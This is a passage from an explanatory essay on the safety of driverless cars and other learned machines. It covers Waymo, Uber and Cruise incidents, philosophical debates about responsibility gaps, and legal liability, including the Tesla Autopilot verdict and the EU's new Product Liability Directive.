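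NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to cars that put avoiding other freeway hazards first, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Engineers have to change the software's priorities if it recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else, but they have to improve its perception if it doesn't recognise the zone. Waymo said its update did both, and it also improved its advance information about planned closures. The company resumed freeway service on 25 June.

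Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November, according to the new recall documents reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, a Waymo in San Francisco also tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind them.

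California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with construction workers and equipment. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the department, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that new corrections work. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, and on 30 November it was still working on a permanent fix.

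A hazard analysis should have covered construction zones before the first driverless freeway trip, and Waymo's engineers very likely considered them. It is more useful to ask what evidence there was in June that the new software would keep cars out of those zones. A test on recordings of the Phoenix and Bay Area incidents would have shown only that the software handled those layouts. Retraining SMIRK would have raised the same problem.

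Conventional safeguards help with part of this. A digital map of planned closures can keep a car off a closed ramp without any learned perception, but it can't show cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago. Keeping the cars off freeways altogether is also containment, and it works completely, but it makes trips slower and puts the cars on more streets where pedestrians walk.

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped at an intersection when one of the police officers directing traffic by hand signalled. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo sent out an update between mid-September and 6 November.

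Here too, a monitor could have held the car until an officer waved it on. But officers sometimes walk away without signalling, and a car still waiting for a signal would block the intersection. Deciding when an instruction has expired requires some understanding of what the officer is doing, and supporters of the model-centred view want to train models to make that kind of judgement.

### How obvious the questions were beforehand

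The questions above are easy to write after an accident. Beforehand, each would have been one of hundreds, and an engineer working through them all might have spent most of the time on hazards that never hurt anyone. In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook the competing risks. Uber suppressed braking because false alarms can cause rear-end crashes, and Cruise programmed its taxis to clear the lane because stopped cars get hit.

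Earlier warnings are a fairer test of whether a hazard was foreseeable than how obvious a question looks now. By this standard, the closed lanes were plainly foreseeable by the autumn of 2026. People crossing a road in Tempe away from a crosswalk were plainly foreseeable too. The school bus defect was foreseeable in general terms, since the law on school buses is clear, but it appeared only when an update changed how two features interacted. The Cruise crash had the least warning.

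Three of the failures also resemble each other. Uber's software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements when her label changed, Cruise's taxi drove off while the woman it had just hit was underneath, and the Waymo moved when it lost sight of the officer. Each car acted as if something no longer mattered once its sensors or labels no longer indicated it. After the Tempe crash, an engineer in 2018 could have asked more generally what a car does when it loses track of something important, and that question might have led the engineer to both later hazards. Nobody can be sure, because it is much easier to find a pattern in three known failures than to pick the right one out of thousands of uneventful trips.

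### What the failures show about the four views

Uber's testing unit had no formal safety plan, so ordinary safety management might have been enough to restore a second operator and a working emergency brake. That weakens the Tempe crash as evidence for a special kind of safety case. The perception system's changing labels for the pedestrian are stronger evidence, because they were a functional insufficiency.

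Waymo's record is harder for supporters of safety cases to explain, because the company uses one and its cars still entered closed lanes after two rounds of corrections. The safety case may have left out the hazard, underestimated it, or relied on weak evidence that the corrections had worked. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the case. Having a safety case therefore doesn't guarantee that a maker will find such problems before the public does.

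Containment would very likely have saved Herzberg or reduced her injuries. It worked less well in San Francisco, where the fallback manoeuvre itself dragged the woman. The two cases suggest that an independent brake is probably much safer than a fallback that has to drive the car.

Supporters of the track-record view can point out that nobody was hurt in the eleven entries into closed lanes, but eleven entries are too few to rule out a high injury rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 24% per entry, and the real uncertainty is greater because several cars entered the same zone together. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling when California imposed the ban. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways too, the ban may cause more injuries than it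 prevents, but the comparison that shows Waymo's large advantage excludes freeways.

Injury counts can even mislead about which incidents reveal a defect. Waymo estimates from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 mph instead of under 6 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). NHTSA is still examining whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school. An injury count would rank this crash as worse than a dozen closed-lane incidents, although those incidents show a clear defect and the crash may not if Waymo's estimate is right.

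The model-centred view fits the traffic break and the hidden officer best. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering a traffic break for the first time and being confused, but slowing down anyway because police cars were swerving across the road with their lights on. A car with such common sense would not need a special rule for traffic breaks. Waymo's repeated repairs show how hard it is to confirm that a system has that common sense.

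### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The known accidents are a poor sample because people study them only after something has gone wrong, so they don't show how many accidents a safety case, a monitor or a well-trained model prevented. For a better test, makers could file their hazard lists and risk estimates with an independent body before each release, and researchers could later compare these with what happened. Safety cases would deserve much more trust if most serious incidents appeared on the lists with realistic estimates, but critics who see safety cases as paperwork would have a strong argument if most were missing.

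Researchers could test containment on the same incidents by replaying the sensor recordings through a simple monitor, without tuning it to those incidents, and counting how many it would have stopped. They would also need to run the monitor on thousands of ordinary trips to see how often it braked needlessly. The same recordings could test a newly trained model, provided its developers had not seen the recordings.

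The crash record needs to include counts of encounters as well as injuries. For school buses, it would list how many stopped buses robotaxis and human drivers each encountered and how many they passed illegally. Over several years, these counts would also show whether companies with more violations later injure more people. If they don't, regulators could reasonably pay less attention to harmless violations and more to injuries.

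Waymo's return to California's freeways could provide some of this evidence. The company could state in advance how often it expects its cars to enter a closed lane. If it predicted at most one entry in 10,000 closures, it could confirm that figure with 95% confidence after its cars encountered about 30,000 closures without entering one, provided the encounters were independent and the software did not change. Some of these encounters could come from test drives with a human at the wheel, before any passenger rides without a driver.

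## Can anyone fairly be blamed when a learned machine causes harm?

The only person prosecutors charged over Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe was the operator whose job was to watch the road. They did not charge Uber, although its software had discarded the record of where Herzberg had been walking. Some philosophers think that after many accidents with learned machines nobody will deserve blame, because nobody had the knowledge and control that blame requires. They call this a responsibility gap. It is the moral part of a wider accountability gap, in which there may also be no one who has to pay the victim or explain what happened.

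### The argument that nobody deserves the blame

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts with how people assign blame for ordinary machines. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, because everyone knows what a burning candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, an operating manual gives the user control over a machine by telling them what it will do.

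1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A learning machine acts on what it has picked up from data or experience. Its makers can't read this in the finished network, so they can't predict everything the machine will do.
3. The user can't predict it either, because no manual can describe behaviour that the makers don't know about.
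4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it works too fast or has information that people lack.
5. Neither the maker nor the user therefore deserves blame for some of the harm the machine does, and it would be unjust to blame them anyway.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that adjusts how it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and one day it gallops into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias thinks society can't give up learning machines, so it has to find a way to deal with such cases.

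The robot dog is a strong example because it keeps learning after it is sold. A maker can avoid this by freezing the network's weights before release and testing that version. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* that approval of a vehicle type relies on the thousandth vehicle behaving like the first. If each copy learns from its own surroundings, the copies will start to behave differently, and engineers may be unable to tell a design error from something one machine has learned.

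Matthias's argument also requires more knowledge than blame usually does. He dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing how most lifts perform doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work properly. But a motorist who speeds past a school is to blame for hitting a child, even though he couldn't have known which child would run out. Uber's engineers could likewise have known that people cross roads away from crosswalks, without being able to know that Herzberg would do so that night. Porter, Habli and colleagues add that ignorance is no excuse for someone who took too little care to find out. Matthias's argument therefore works best for kinds of harm that even a careful maker would not have anticipated.

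### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible and rejects every candidate. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they can't control a machine that learns any more than parents can control their adult children. The commanding officer would be responsible for an artillery shell that landed off target, but the more autonomous a weapon is, the less control the officer has over it. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

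Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. It would be unfair for an army to simply assign the blame to the commanding officer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

This conclusion doesn't transfer easily to driverless cars. People already accept that some road deaths are accidents that nobody is to blame for. Sparrow also treats the autonomous weapons of 2007 like long-range artillery, holding the officer who orders their use responsible. A driverless taxi that fails to brake for someone in a dark coat seems more like a stray shell than like the aircraft that decides to kill prisoners. The company that sends the taxi out knows that the taxi will sometimes fail, even if the company doesn't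 know when.

### Gaps in explanation and care

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of several problems. The table applies the paper's distinctions to an imaginary robotaxi company.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A taxi injures a cyclist in a way that no careful person could have foreseen |
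| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part in what happened | An engineer can't tell the cyclist why the software didn't brake |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions | A licensing agency can't explain why it approved the taxi, because the evidence is a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A manager thinks only about the launch date |

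Both learning software and large organisations contribute to these gaps. A driverless car may depend on a carmaker, a software supplier, a data company and a regulator, each with a reasonable excuse when something goes wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which long predates machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful. Their distinctions also show the limits of a technical remedy. Engineers who could read a network's reasoning could explain the accident to the cyclist, but the manager might still consider only the launch date.

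### The decision to take the risk

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can extend to new technologies. That is plausible, since people already blame companies as well as individuals. But flexibility doesn't guarantee fairness, because a flexible practice can also lead people to blame the wrong person.

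*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that someone who decides to use an autonomous machine is responsible for the kinds of accident they could foresee, even if they can't predict or prevent a particular one. In the same way, a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist is responsible, despite having no control over the car at that moment, because they knew about the risk and chose to drive. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

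The chapter gives a good answer to the claim that losing control of a machine removes responsibility for what it does. It is less convincing about who is responsible, because it treats the occupant as the most obvious candidate in a self-driving car. A robotaxi passenger knows almost nothing about the software, while the company has the test results and can take the car off the road.

Taking a known risk also isn't always wrong. Every motorist knows they might hit someone, and the driver with epilepsy is to blame only if the risk was unreasonably high. If a robotaxi injures far fewer people than human drivers would, as Waymo's record suggests, a company may be right to release it even knowing that it will injure someone. The company would then owe the injured person an explanation, but might not deserve blame.

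In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener builds a theory on this difference between explanation and blame. If a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, he is not at fault, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise this as a form of moral responsibility.

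In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software speeds up a car when the fog seems to clear, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash, because responsibility is not divided into shares. On this view, an accident with a learned machine leaves too many responsible people rather than none. That would largely settle who has to explain the accident, but it would not show that any of them deserves blame.

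Perhaps nobody needs to be blamed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that engineers can often correct a fault without anyone being punished, and that a funeral can honour a victim without a culprit. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people should sometimes welcome gaps in responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's comparison of AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. They reply that it is far from clear whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges. Until someone does, a company can't show that an accident happened despite reasonable care.

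### Four senses of responsibility in the Tempe crash

People who argue about who was responsible for an accident may mean different things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses:

- Causal responsibility means having been one of the causes. Something counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome.
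- Role responsibility means having a task or duty, such as maintaining the brakes.
- Moral responsibility applies to people who caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result. They deserve blame if they also fell below a moral standard.
- Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay.

The table applies these senses to the Tempe crash. It covers only criminal law.

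| | Causal | Role | Moral | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Lost track of Herzberg's path | A task, but no duties | None | None |
| Operator | Was not watching | Watch the road and take over | To blame for looking at her phone | Pleaded guilty |
| Engineers | Designed the tracking and the one-second delay | Allow for people crossing anywhere | Depends on what each knew and could change | Not charged |
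| Uber | Put one operator in the car and rarely checked on its operators | Run the tests safely | Strong candidate for blame | Not charged |

Herzberg's decision to cross at that spot was also a cause, but being a cause is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Porter and colleagues think the software can't be morally responsible because it can't choose to act differently. The engineers are harder to judge. They chose to suppress braking because false alarms are dangerous too. It is fair to ask them to explain that choice, but an engineer who had objected and been overruled would deserve little blame. Uber's managers had more control because they decided how to staff and supervise the tests.

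Separating the senses of responsibility also helps to decide exactly what someone is responsible for. Porter and colleagues imagine a crewless cargo ship that loses its connection to a remote operator just before a collision. Salt has covered the cameras, so the ship's software fails to identify the other vessel in time. The operator is not morally responsible for failing to steer, because steering had become impossible. But the operator may fairly be blamed for not radioing a warning to the other crew, if that was still possible.

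### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

Companies often put a person in charge of a machine they don't fully trust. But watching a machine that nearly always works is harder than operating it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. In flight-simulator experiments that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993, people flew manually while a computer checked for engine faults. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at noticing the computer's mistakes if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. They noticed the mistakes easily when they had nothing else to do, so a supervisor's other tasks matter too.

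Suppose a test car's software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles, and an operator rides 100 miles in each shift. The operator would have to step in about once in 100 shifts, and looking away during the others would have no consequences. An operator who looked down 34% of the time, as the one in Tempe did, would miss about a third of the mistakes even with perfect reactions to the rest. The car and operator together would therefore fail once in about 29,000 miles, making the car about three times safer than it would be without the operator. If the software improved to one mistake in 100,000 miles, the operator would have even less reason to keep watching.

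An attentive person may still have too little time. A driver who has been reading might need five seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer. At 110 km/h, the car covers about 150 metres in that time, so a warning 60 metres before an obstacle comes too late. Uber's software alerted the driver about 0.2 seconds before the impact. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clear, suited to the situation, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Instant takeover is not achievable. Yet Porter and colleagues point out that drivers who switch on a self-driving mode have to accept this duty, even though they often have too little time to fulfil it.

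Remote supervisors can also make mistakes. In Austin, a Waymo assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus. Telling assistants to be more careful might prevent some such mistakes, but the company also chose to let one wrong answer override the car's caution.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a whole system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Porter and colleagues explain that this person is usually the nearest operator, because stepping in was the operator's job and the failure to do so is the easiest part of the accident to see. Blaming the operator can draw attention away from people who made worse decisions earlier.

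The Tempe operator was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber.

Elish's term only partly fits this outcome. The operator knew that her job was to watch the road, and she could have done so instead of looking at her phone. Porter and colleagues agree that she was negligent. Some blame was therefore fair, though it would have been much less fair if she had watched the road all evening and glanced at the dashboard at the wrong moment. She was a crumple zone because she alone carried criminal liability for a crash to which Uber's engineering and poor supervision had also contributed. She pleaded guilty, so no trial examined how much of the blame belonged to others.

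A company can deserve blame for weak safety management even if no criminal law fits what it did, so the decision not to charge Uber doesn't show that the company was morally blameless. Prosecutors have to prove a specific offence, usually including a guilty state of mind, which is difficult when many employees each made a small contribution.

### Recording who accepted which risk

A safety case could narrow the responsibility gap by recording who accepted each risk and on what evidence. Suppose a robotaxi's safety case names the manager who accepted the estimate of how often the camera software fails to detect people. Three weeks after release, data from the fleet show that the true rate is five times higher, but the manager keeps the taxis running. If a taxi then hits someone the software failed to detect, the manager will have known about the danger and been able to stop the fleet. If the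 safety case had named no one, everyone might honestly say they thought a colleague was dealing with it.

The record can also show that people made a decision instead of leaving it to the software. Burton and colleagues trace the responsibility gap to the same causes as the semantic gap, since a car's behaviour can't reflect intentions its designers never managed to specify. They recommend that designers use reflective equilibrium, a method from moral and political philosophy in which people compare general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise both until the two are consistent. A team could use it to decide when a taxi may cross a solid line to pass a parked van. If the manoeuvre later injured someone, the team could at least explain why it had allowed it.

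If nobody listed a hazard, the record can only show how carefully the engineers searched for hazards. If they skipped an obvious check, such as replaying old drives to look for unstable labels, not knowing about the hazard doesn't excuse them. If the search was thorough, there may be nobody to blame, though the company would still have to explain the accident.

A long list of signatures could also make blame harder to assign. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes how the crewman responsible for the doors had gone to sleep and left them open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had left out lights that might have helped. Several people were responsible, but it was very hard to say how responsible each one was. Forty signatures on a safety case could cause the same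 difficulty if each signatory checks one part and trusts the others to have checked the rest. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod case, and it still missed the fire risk. Some people will also be reluctant to sign, as SMIRK's industrial partners were.

If Kiener is right that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided up, forty people who sign a safety case don't each bear a fortieth of it. But they may act as though they did, so the organisation has to make clear who decides. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can already do this for autonomous weapons. A robotaxi company could copy it by giving each assumption in the safety case one owner and requiring a senior executive who can stop the release to sign for the whole case.

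Holding the signer responsible is fair only if the role meets Porter and colleagues' conditions. A safety manager who receives 2,000 pages the day before the launch, and whose bonus depends on launching on time, has neither the time to check the safety case nor the freedom to reject it. If the taxi then injures someone, the manager will be the easiest person to identify, but the people who set the deadline may deserve more of the blame.

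## Who pays for the harm in law?

Someone injured by a learned machine may need money for treatment and lost wages even if nobody deserves moral blame. If they can't get it from anyone who made, ran or used the machine, there is a liability gap. Burton and colleagues point out that a prosecutor has to prove much greater fault than an injured person seeking compensation in a civil court, and some civil claims require no fault at all.

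### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is the usual claim against a careless driver. The victim must prove that the driver owed them a duty of care, drove less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and caused the injury by doing so. English courts have long accepted that drivers owe other road users this duty (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, 2019, *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*), so most disputes are about how the person drove.

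Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took all reasonable care. Vicarious liability is one example. If a shop assistant carelessly pushes a trolley into a customer, the shop has to pay, however well it trained the assistant. Manufacturers are also strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products. The victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

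Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) applies the several kinds of defect recognised in American law to robots. A single robot may differ from its design, for example because someone miswired a sensor. The maker may have failed to warn of a risk, or the design itself may be unsafe. A functional insufficiency usually leads to a claim about the design, because every copy of the machine has it.

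### One injury and four possible defendants

Suppose a garden centre uses a wheeled robot to carry crates of plants. A customer kneels to read a label, and the robot drives into her and breaks her wrist. Its learned software failed to detect her because the training data contained few kneeling people. None of the robot's parts had broken. One company supplied the model, another built the robot, an integrator set it up for the shop, and the garden centre operates it. The table shows what the customer could argue against each of them. The last column is based on the European Union's new product liability rules.

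| Defendant | Negligence | Defective product |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Tested the model carelessly, or didn't tell the robot maker about its weakness | The model was a defective component that made the robot defective |
| Robot maker | Relied on the model without a reasonable backup, such as a sensor near the floor | The robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| Integrator | Set the speed too high for a shop full of customers | Only if it substantially modified the robot, perhaps by retraining the model |
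| Operator | Ignored the instructions or earlier near misses | Usually none, unless it built or substantially modified the robot |

All four may have a good defence to the negligence claim. The garden centre bought a reputable robot and followed the instructions, and Burton and colleagues expect that a user who does this will rarely be at fault. The integrator used the speed that the maker recommended. The model supplier tested its model in warehouses and never promised that it would work among shoppers. The robot maker is the most promising defendant because it chose the sensors and the model, but it may have followed every standard that existed.

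If a shop assistant pushing a trolley had hit the customer, the customer would have needed to prove only that the assistant was careless. A robot isn't a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong, so the shop isn't vicariously liable for it. Burton and colleagues see this as the source of the liability gap. The customer can partly fill the gap by suing the manufacturer, but she then has to prove a defect in a machine she knows nothing about. An injured employee might be better off, because workers' compensation schemes usually pay without proof of fault.

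### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

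Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes two design defects that the judge allowed the plaintiffs to argue. The first was that drivers could switch Autopilot on outside its operational design domain. Tesla's instructions limited it to divided highways without cross traffic, but it also worked on this two-lane road. The second was that Tesla arguably did too little to keep drivers attentive. McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times in three months for ignoring its warnings, including once on the journey that ended in the crash. Each time, he could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive.

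The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The amounts work out as follows:

- compensation for all the harm: about $129 million;
- Tesla's 33% share: $42.6 million;
- punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla: $200 million;
- Tesla's total: $242.6 million.

Legal 500's figure of $329 million for the same verdict includes the share of the driver, McGee. In Florida a defendant generally owes only its own share, so the victims could seek the other $86 million only from McGee. He had settled with them for an undisclosed sum, and few drivers could pay $86 million.

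The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that in November Tesla was asking a federal appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash. The Washington Legal Foundation also argues, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. The punitive damages are almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation, but only about one and a half times the compensation for all the harm.

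Business groups also object to the finding of a defect, arguing in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that the plaintiffs named no car sold in 2019 that would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The groups also warn that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, and that verdicts like this put an "innovation tax" on safety technology.

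The argument about braking is reasonable, since Uber suppressed its own emergency braking for the same reason. It is weaker against the other two features the plaintiffs wanted, a limit on where Autopilot works and a camera that monitors the driver. General Motors had sold a system with both since 2017. It is harder to know whether these features would have saved Benavides, because the driver, who bent down for his phone at 62 mph, might have done so in any car.

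### Who holds the logs

The plaintiffs needed Autopilot's record of the crash, but Tesla told them it didn't have the data. They hired a hacker, who found the data, marked for deletion, on a chip from the wrecked car (Thadani and Siddiqui, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*). The chip also held confirmation that Tesla had received a copy within moments of the crash, according to a passage of the same report quoted by FlowingData (2025). Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

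Logs matter because the same injury can have different causes. In the garden centre, they would help show whom the customer should sue.

| What the log shows | Most likely defendant |
|---|---|
| The model never detected the customer | Model supplier or robot maker |
| The model detected her, but the robot took too long to stop | Robot maker |
| Someone raised the speed limit during installation | Integrator |
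| The robot nearly hit three other customers that month | Operator |

Video from the shop's ceiling camera would show none of this, except perhaps the near misses. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* lists what the record may need to include: the state of the sensors, the versions of the model and controller, the proposed movement, the safety layer's decision and the command to the actuators. The maker should also keep a copy of the model as it was on the day of the accident, because otherwise, after an update, an expert can't replay the accident with the software that caused it.

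The victim usually has none of these records. The maker may hold the robot's logs, the model supplier the training data, and the operator the maintenance history. An article on Mondaq therefore advises these companies to settle access to logs in their contracts. That helps them in disputes with each other, but the victim isn't a party to the contracts and needs a court order to get the logs.

### Whether ordinary tort law already copes

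Tort law is the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongs such as negligence. Some lawyers see no need for special rules, and they can point to cases going back decades. In the early 1980s, a Michigan jury awarded $10 million over the death of a worker killed by a factory robot. Legal 500 finds that American courts are increasingly willing to apply product liability to software and AI, even when a company supplies robots as a service. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court in the Tesla case that liability encourages companies to build safer products.

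The Tesla verdict supports this view only in part. The plaintiffs didn't have to explain what any neural network had learned, because they could show where drivers could switch Autopilot on and how it checked their attention. But the customer in the garden centre has to criticise the model or make a case that doesn't depend on it.

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, the product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, but few people know what to expect of a robot in a shop. Under the risk-utility test, the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The customer's expert could propose training the model on more kneeling people, but would need the supplier's data to show that this would have helped, and would have to check that the retrained model didn't start failing to detect other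 people. A distance sensor near the floor that stops the robot is much easier to defend in court, because the expert can test it without access to the model. The safeguards that advocates of containment recommend can therefore also help victims prove their case.

Even a case that is easy to argue may cost too much to bring. Suppose the customer's broken wrist is worth $40,000 in damages, she has a 60% chance of winning, and her experts cost $100,000 that she can't recover. She would lose $76,000 on average by suing. The same experts would have been a minor expense for the victims of the Florida crash, who still waited more than six years for a verdict. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) notes that many states generally impose no liability on a manufacturer that took reasonable care and met the state of the art, so she might prove exactly what happened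 and still get nothing.

Ordinary tort law can therefore produce very large awards for deaths and severe injuries, at least where the plaintiffs can find a fault outside the learned component. It works much less well for less serious injuries such as broken wrists, which are far more common.

### Europe's new rules on proof

The EU has made defects easier to prove. Member states must put the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market from that day on, and older products stay under rules from 1985. Several changes would help the customer in the garden centre:

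- **Software is a product.** The model supplier can't escape by arguing that it sold only code.
- **The maker's responsibility continues after the sale.** If the maker controls the robot's updates, it is liable for a defective update and for failing to supply one that safety required.
- **The defendant must disclose evidence.** Once the customer has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the companies she sues to hand over relevant logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets.
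- **The court can presume a defect.** It does so if a defendant withholds that evidence. It also does so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that a defect is likely. The defendant can then try to prove the opposite.
- **Each liable company can owe the whole amount.** Someone else's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. A maker in Tesla's position would owe compensation for all the harm instead of a third of it, and could then try to recover money from the driver.

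Burton and colleagues criticised the older rules because a maker could defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale. Makers can no longer use this defence for software they control.

Some uncertainty remains for machines that are dangerous without being broken. A court must also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use. If a robot drives into a kneeling customer, she will call that a malfunction, but the maker may reply that the robot worked as designed. Releasing a better update after the accident doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, although the court can take a recall into account. The maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence should fail in this case, because customers commonly kneel in garden centres.

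Many EU countries will miss the deadline for putting the new Product Liability Directive into national law. About two months before it, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Ireland hadn't published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An EU directive doesn't bind private companies directly, so a customer in a late country may have to rely on the old rules for now.

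German experts also disagreed about when victims should see the evidence. At a hearing described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a consumer organisation wanted victims to have a right to disclosure before they go to court. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need, because a company that expects a court order has a reason to show its evidence early and deter a hopeless claim. That may be true when the evidence strongly favours the company. But a victim with a $40,000 claim still has to sue to find out whether the case is worth bringing.

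The Directive mostly covers companies that make, import or sell products, so a negligence claim against the garden centre remains under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to link an operator's fault to the harm an AI system caused. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in 2025 amid worries about over-regulation. Britain isn't bound by either text. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products, but its final report is not expected before late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

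### Three proposals for who should answer

Widen, a law professor, and Koopman want courts to treat a driverless car's software as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver. In their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the test is whether the car was at least as careful as an attentive, unimpaired person would have been in similar circumstances. If not, the computer driver was negligent and the maker pays. The victim needs to show only how the car drove, as in any other road accident. Product liability would keep its usual role, according to Safe Autonomy's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023).

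Under this test, Elaine Herzberg's family could have argued that an attentive driver would have slowed down for a woman crossing the road, without having to find out that the software had discarded her earlier positions. A company also couldn't use its fleet's good record to defend one careless manoeuvre, just as a motorist who runs a red light can't rely on 20 years without an accident.

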